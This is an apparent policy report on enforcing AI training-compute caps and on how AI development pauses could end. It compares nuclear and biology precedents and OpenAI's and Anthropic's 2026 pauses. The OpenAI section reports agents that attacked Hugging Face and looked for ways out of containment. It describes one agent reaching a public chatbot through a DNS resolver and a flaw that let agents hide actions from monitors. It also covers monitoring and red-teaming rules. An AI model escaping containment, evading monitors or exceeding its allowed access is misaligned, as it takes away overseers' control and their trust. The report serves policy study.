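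The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open study, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide a site would make their task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Satellite images alone are therefore not enough to enforce a cap below about 10²⁶ FLOP, and against a determined state they may not be enough even for a cap of 10²⁷.

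Satellite monitoring has the advantage of needing nobody's permission. Cold War treaties protected it by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites. AMC Insights (2026) found ten such clauses in its set of past treaties, all in agreements between two countries, so a similar clause in a worldwide AI treaty would be new.

### Electricity

Utilities can look for much smaller sites. Parshall estimates that sixteen H100s use as much electricity as about 20 American homes, so nobody could run them unnoticed on a household meter. A business running them on its own meter would usually stand out too, because the load stays high all night.

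Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. That would not be enough for a treaty against superintelligence, which could not tolerate one violation in five. Such searches also intrude on privacy. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of heavy users to help them find cannabis growers, and a digital rights group sued.

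Chips that share a meter with a much larger customer would not show up in this way. Officials could respond with random inspections. Suppose 130 of 235,000 possible sites hide chips. The chance that an inspector misses all of them in k random visits is about

(1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)ᵏ

Parshall estimates how many inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site belonging to a secret training run of a given size. In one case, this would take roughly 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years.

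| Secret run, split among many small sites (FLOP) | Inspections a year, main estimate | Inspections a year, less favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 21,000–24,000 | 37,000–40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 1,200–2,800 | 5,600–7,400 |
| 10²⁷ | Under 300 | 460–900 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one site exposes the whole project. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP might need only one site, and inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the candidate sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. That would take more than 110,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency makes.

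These figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit and that nobody falsifies the meter readings. They also leave out sites that generate their own power. An American regulator can trust readings from American meters, but it would have no reason to trust readings from a rival government.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Inspections can confirm that a suspected site is a data centre, where other methods can only suggest it, because the inside of a data centre is hard to mistake for anything else. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections could begin immediately if countries granted access. Nuclear monitoring offers encouraging precedents. Inspectors from the United States and the Soviet successor states made hundreds of visits in the first few years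 of the START I treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

But the MIRI draft treaty allows only 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so only the host government could carry out random searches on the scale Parshall describes. Foreign inspectors would need informants and intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people at a company know, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If the 100 people are carefully chosen military officers with a 0.1 per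 cent chance each, it is under 10 per cent. The individual reporting chances are invented, but they show why the same programme could work well against a company and badly against a state.

Spies can look for every kind of violation and need no treaty. But they often can't show their evidence without exposing a source, so a third country may not believe the accusation. A government also can't easily prove its innocence to a rival that suspects it.

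### Devices in the chips or around them

Hardware mechanisms are most useful inside data centres that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds. Security features built into a chip could keep a protected record of what the chip runs. Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips and check it against the operator's account. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs, and inspectors could then rerun part of a declared job to see whether the measurements match.

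Features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each side would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or tampered with. Cable devices and sensors could be added to existing chips. All three approaches still have unsolved problems, and Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, they knew of no significant progress towards such mechanisms, and installing them in existing chips could take another year or two.

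*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more hopeful. It argues that, with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years by installing simple single-purpose devices and building one data centre that both sides trust to check the results in private. This plan still requires new equipment, so it offers little to a government that wants a treaty now.

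Inspectors have cruder options that need no new devices. They could insist on slow cables between chips, because with the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections than answering users' questions did. They could also have the chips switched off and check that none are turned back on. This is easy to verify but expensive, since the owner loses all income from the chips. Good hardware monitoring would make a treaty much cheaper for the countries that comply, and therefore easier to agree on.

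A monitoring device can't report on a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected. Even with perfect chip monitoring, governments would still need sales records, inspections and informants to find the chips.

### What could weaken a cap

The main difficulty in known data centres is telling training from ordinary use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a power meter outside the chips could do this. According to Parshall's summary, they found that it could, because training has a characteristic rhythm. They tested their method on simulated power data, and it is still unproven in working data centres whose operators want to hide training. Training and ordinary use are also becoming more alike, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

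Developers can spread one training run over many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that this leaves a growing gap in enforcement, but that chip registries combined with whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work could close it.

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem, because a cap, like a threshold, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. Enforcers would then have to find training runs that use about as much power as a shop, rather than as much as a city.

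This is why the draft also restricts research, but those restrictions are much harder to verify than the cap. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher may need only a few ordinary computers, or none, to develop a better method. Even partly effective restrictions would give inspectors more time before the cap had to be lowered.

Officials also can't undo a violation they discover after the model has been trained. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because copies are so easy to store and run, nobody could prove to a rival that all of them had been deleted.

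### What size of cap could work now

Published proposals for a cap range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey. The table gives a rough judgement of how confident a government could be, with today's tools, that nobody was breaking a cap of each size. The treaty column assumes that foreign inspectors can access all known large data centres.

| Cap (FLOP) | National cap | Treaty between rivals |
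|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | High | Moderate |
| 10²⁶ | Fairly high | Low to moderate |
| 10²⁵ | Moderate, with a chip registry and many inspections | Low |
| 10²⁴ | Low | Very low |

A US national cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable now. Few companies have enough chips, the missing computing time would show up in an audit, and a secret project would need hundreds of people to keep quiet. At 10²⁴, most companies would probably still obey, because they have investors, lawyers and employees who don't want to go to prison. Confidence in this is low, because a company could exceed the lower cap overnight with a single large data centre.

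A treaty that caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP would have a reasonable chance of exposing a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach the cap, and a site that could reach it in a few months would be one of the largest industrial buildings in the country. The chance isn't higher mainly because about a million chips are unaccounted for. No one could verify the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the draft's own schedule allows two years just to register the smallest clusters it covers.

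The caps that are easiest to enforce also restrain developers least. In mid-2025, a cap of 10²⁷ floating-point operations would have forbidden few models or none. A government that may want a lower cap later therefore has good reason to count the AI chips in its country now, while most of them are in a few large data centres. It could do this without agreeing with anyone about how dangerous AI is.

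Deciding how much confidence in verification is enough is a political choice. In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviets would accept no more than three. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty could similarly cap only the largest training runs until inspectors could detect smaller ones.

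On the five-stage test, a compute cap needs only a count of operations at the trigger, duty and judgement stages. Detection doesn't need model evaluation either, but it does require governments to know reliably where chips are and what they are used for, which they currently know only for large sites. The parties to a treaty would also have to agree on whose evidence to believe. The MIRI draft would still require judgements about models in two places. Officials could pause an approved run that showed "worrisome" capabilities, and they would have to decide which research brings superintelligence closer. Release would also depend on technical tools, because officials would test new models to decide whether the cap should move, and the agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

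## When should an AI pause end?

A government can start a pause at any time without knowing how dangerous AI models are, but ending one is harder. If the pause has to last until AI is safe, as in the MIRI draft treaty, officials will need much better evaluations than today's. A pause can instead end on a fixed date or when somebody finishes a set task, but then it may end before anyone knows whether it is safe to resume development.

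In each of two pauses in biology and two at OpenAI, most of the work restarted once people had finished a particular task. Nobody had measured the overall danger by then.

### Five kinds of exit condition

An exit condition is the stated circumstance in which a pause ends.

| What ends the pause | Does it need mature tools? | How it can end too early | How it can fail to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | No | The date arrives before anyone has learned anything | Lawmakers keep extending it |
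| A completed procedure, such as a security review | Only if someone has to judge the result | People finish the steps without reducing the danger | The people responsible miss their deadlines |
| A technical demonstration of safety | Yes | A dangerous model passes a poor test | Nobody can design a convincing test |
| Expert consensus | Indirectly, because experts need evidence | Experts agree for bad reasons | A minority keeps disagreeing |
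| A political decision | No | Lobbying or fear of a rival prevails | No politician wants the blame for restarting |

Many proposals combine two conditions for ending a pause, and whether both must be met greatly affects how long the pause is likely to last. If each condition has an independent 30 per cent chance of being met within a year, the pause has a 51 per cent chance of ending that year when either condition is enough, but a 9 per cent chance when both are required.

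### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. They also wanted powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable".

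No major lab paused. If they all had, the six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before most of today's evaluations existed. Few people would claim that the second condition has been met even now, so a pause that depended on it would be in its fourth year.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in", but it gives no numerical threshold for either. Sixty per cent of researchers might count as a broad consensus, or it might take 95 per cent. The researchers who know the models best mostly work for the companies that want to build them. Polls can measure public opinion, but the results depend on how the question is worded. Newsweek cites a poll in which 91 per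 cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that doesn't show whether they would accept superintelligence with guardrails.

Supporters can reply that nobody should build superintelligence if experts can't agree that it is safe. This position is consistent, but it amounts to a ban that may be permanent, and supporters would have to defend it as one.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour viruses. The pause would last until either biologists had evaluated the hazards better or "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

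About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They still didn't know how hazardous the experiments were, so they used the second exit. Most work could restart under containment that became stricter as the suspected hazard rose, while the most worrying experiments stayed on hold. The containment was partly biological. For some riskier experiments, the American rules of 1976 required bacteria so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside laboratory conditions. A biologist could test that by counting survivors. As the work continued without a known accident, officials relaxed the rules.

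The second pause lasted much longer, more than three years. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. The pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. It covered 21 existing projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. Consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but they had too little data on laboratory errors to estimate the absolute chance of an accident well, so they mostly compared the risks of different kinds of experiments. The government adopted a policy and lifted the pause in December 2017.

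Expert consensus would probably not have ended that pause, because two groups of scientists never settled their differences after publishing opposing statements in 2014. The procedure did end it, but left the question of risk to a panel that would review dangerous projects one at a time. The argument returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy, and they missed their 120-day deadline.

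The 1974 pause is the more encouraging precedent because biologists could restart with a safeguard they could measure, a weakened bacterium. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because OpenAI's agents looked for a way out of containment, which a bacterium doesn't do.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause had several parts with different exit conditions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company restricted what its frontier models could do in its research clusters. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. The company had committed to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*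 (2026), published on August 18.

| What stopped | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | A more limited way to run code, then a separate review of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks of strengthening and attacking its own research environments, and wider monitoring |
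| Many Astra workloads | A move to more isolated environments that meet a stricter security standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |

Engineers can finish the first three tasks and check their work. The last condition requires evidence that a model will behave as its developers intend, and OpenAI didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. When the company announced the pause, the two-week stop had ended but that run was still on hold.

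OpenAI also adopted a rule for much shorter pauses. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The improvements failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent being tested on information search found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company said it would end the pause once it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", meaning deliberate attacks on its own system.

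OpenAI resumed training on October 1. By then it had tasked teams of agents with breaking out of their restricted environments and had fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) that the agents had found holes in nearly every service still connected to the training environment.

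Engineers can confirm that they have closed a particular gap but not that no others exist, and finding so many made it more likely that some remained. OpenAI therefore fell back on a cruder precaution and barred internet access during frontier training. That restriction is to last until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient.

No outsider had to agree before either pause ended. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. In August, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) had already described online critics who suspected that labs might cite safety to excuse a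 disappointing training run. The public can't check whether a lab is doing this, but an inspector with access to its records probably could.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a speed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes one. The essay appeared on November 30 and also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

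Amodei would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. He would also require testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies, so outsiders could examine the model during the wait. But the waiting period has a fixed length, so by itself it wouldn't stop the company from using the model afterward, whatever the outsiders had found.

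Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that time, the company won't use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable. Someone has to decide which models and which research this includes. A law could avoid the judgement about models by covering every new model above a compute threshold.

The wait delays progress by much less than its length, because researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose the old model makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 3 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done in 50 days with the new one, so it loses 10 days.

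Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. These results depend on one model's assumptions, but the 126-day figure would have to be too low by a factor of about three for the 60-day wait to cause a year's delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level of capability. Even if each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

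A short wait could still be worthwhile if evaluators found something specific during it. METR's October assessment of Anthropic drew on 78 days of access, about as long as Amodei's proposed wait, and its researchers were still significantly uncertain afterward. Evaluators could do much less in fourteen days.

### Calls for a pause in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders recently declared a national emergency over AI and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin has also called for a pause. Sanders urged "immediate and bold action," but Newsweek reported no condition from either senator for ending a pause.

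Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide federal pause. Congress could create one by statute, and would then have to decide how the pause would end. Slotkin also wants a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Such a committee could review a pause every few months and recommend whether to renew it, which would at least make someone responsible for the decision.

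Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes an ending in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Officials could apply this condition without testing a model, but they would have to judge China's intentions. Depending on how eager they were to restart, they could declare the talks a failure after a month or keep negotiating for years.

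### Would stopping AI be easier than regulating it?

Some supporters of a halt argue that it would be easier to bring the risk down to an acceptable level by stopping AI, through a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips, than by regulating it. They set aside whether politicians would agree to either.

Their argument starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. If both keep developing AI under agreed rules, they have to agree on which computations to allow. They could permit existing models and forbid further training, but people could still use those models to automate AI research, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Permitting some new models would require common safety tests, but no set of tests can show that a model won't turn against its operators, and each country would favour tests that suited its own models. Both countries would also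 still have working chips and models, so either could abandon the agreement and gain an advantage within days. If the chip factories were gone, a country that cheated would need years to rebuild them, which would give the other time to negotiate.

This is a good argument about the period while the halt is in force. Inspectors can check that a factory is closed without evaluating any model, and they don't have to revise a list of approved computations as methods change. They would still have to find the chips that already exist. Negotiators would have to decide which factories to close, since those that make AI chips can also make chips for phones and cars.

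The argument is weaker on how the halt would end. If the two countries ever want to restart, they will have to agree on which tests to use and which computations to permit, as the halt let them avoid doing. They might have better science by then, but they would have fewer advanced models to study and so less chance to develop tests for them. A permanent halt avoids this problem but gives up whatever advanced AI could have offered.

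Critics of the argument object that enforcement is only one kind of difficulty. Someone can accept that regulation is harder to enforce and still prefer it, because it keeps more of the benefits or is more likely to become law. They also question the decision to set politics aside. A country refuses to sign a treaty for much the same reasons that it would later break one, so counting only violations as a difficulty seems arbitrary.

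One reply is to imagine choosing a policy by magic but having no control over how people behave afterwards. That is a fair way to compare two designs, but which one a government should pursue also depends on each one's chance of adoption. Suppose a halt has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and would then work 90 per cent of the time, while regulation has a 40 per cent chance of adoption and would then work 20 per cent of the time. Pursuing the halt would succeed 4.5 per cent of the time and pursuing regulation 8 per cent, even though the halt is a far better policy once adopted. The figures are invented, and someone who thinks regulation would almost never work should reach the opposite conclusion.

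### The case against pausing

A pause delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a one-year pause delayed enough cures that a million more people died. Counting only lives, and with about eight billion people at risk, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That threshold seems low, but a pause reduces the risk only if researchers learn something in that time or governments put better controls in place, and nobody can measure how much either would help. Amodei also believes that careful companies can build AI safely, which makes a pause look less worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for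 it.

Rivals may also continue during a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones could take the lead. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The risk of losing the lead also limits how long a country can pause alone. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, a year-long American pause would probably give China the lead. Amodei has said he would accept a verifiable pause that was "truly global" and included China, though he thinks that unlikely.

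The third objection is that progress builds up during a pause and arrives all at once when the pause ends. Suppose that each year developers can afford four times as much training compute, and better methods triple what they get from each operation. After a one-year pause on large training runs, the first new model could have 12 times the effective compute of the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in several smaller steps and could have noticed problems along the way.

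Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded.

The jump for AI would probably be smaller than calculated, because companies would buy fewer chips during a long pause and couldn't learn from large training runs. Governments could also lift a pause in stages. If they let the effective compute of the largest run double every three months, developers would need about eleven months to use up a twelvefold backlog. The Asilomar scientists did something like this when they let the less worrying experiments restart first. But efficiency gains are hard to measure, so a government would have to approximate this schedule by limiting ordinary training compute more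 tightly.

On the five-stage test, a pause that begins on a set date needs no model evaluations at the trigger, but one that begins when a model becomes critically capable does. The duty is easy to define if it concerns training above a certain amount of compute, and much harder if it forbids building superintelligence or doing research that might lead to it. Detection requires the same search for chips and training runs as a compute cap, and a ban on using a model for research also requires access to a company's internal logs. If the duty is specific, a court can use those records to decide whether it was breached. Release needs no technical tools if the pause ends on a set date or by a vote, though whoever sets the date or votes is still guessing about the danger. A pause that ends only when AI is safe will last at least until someone can show that AI is safe.
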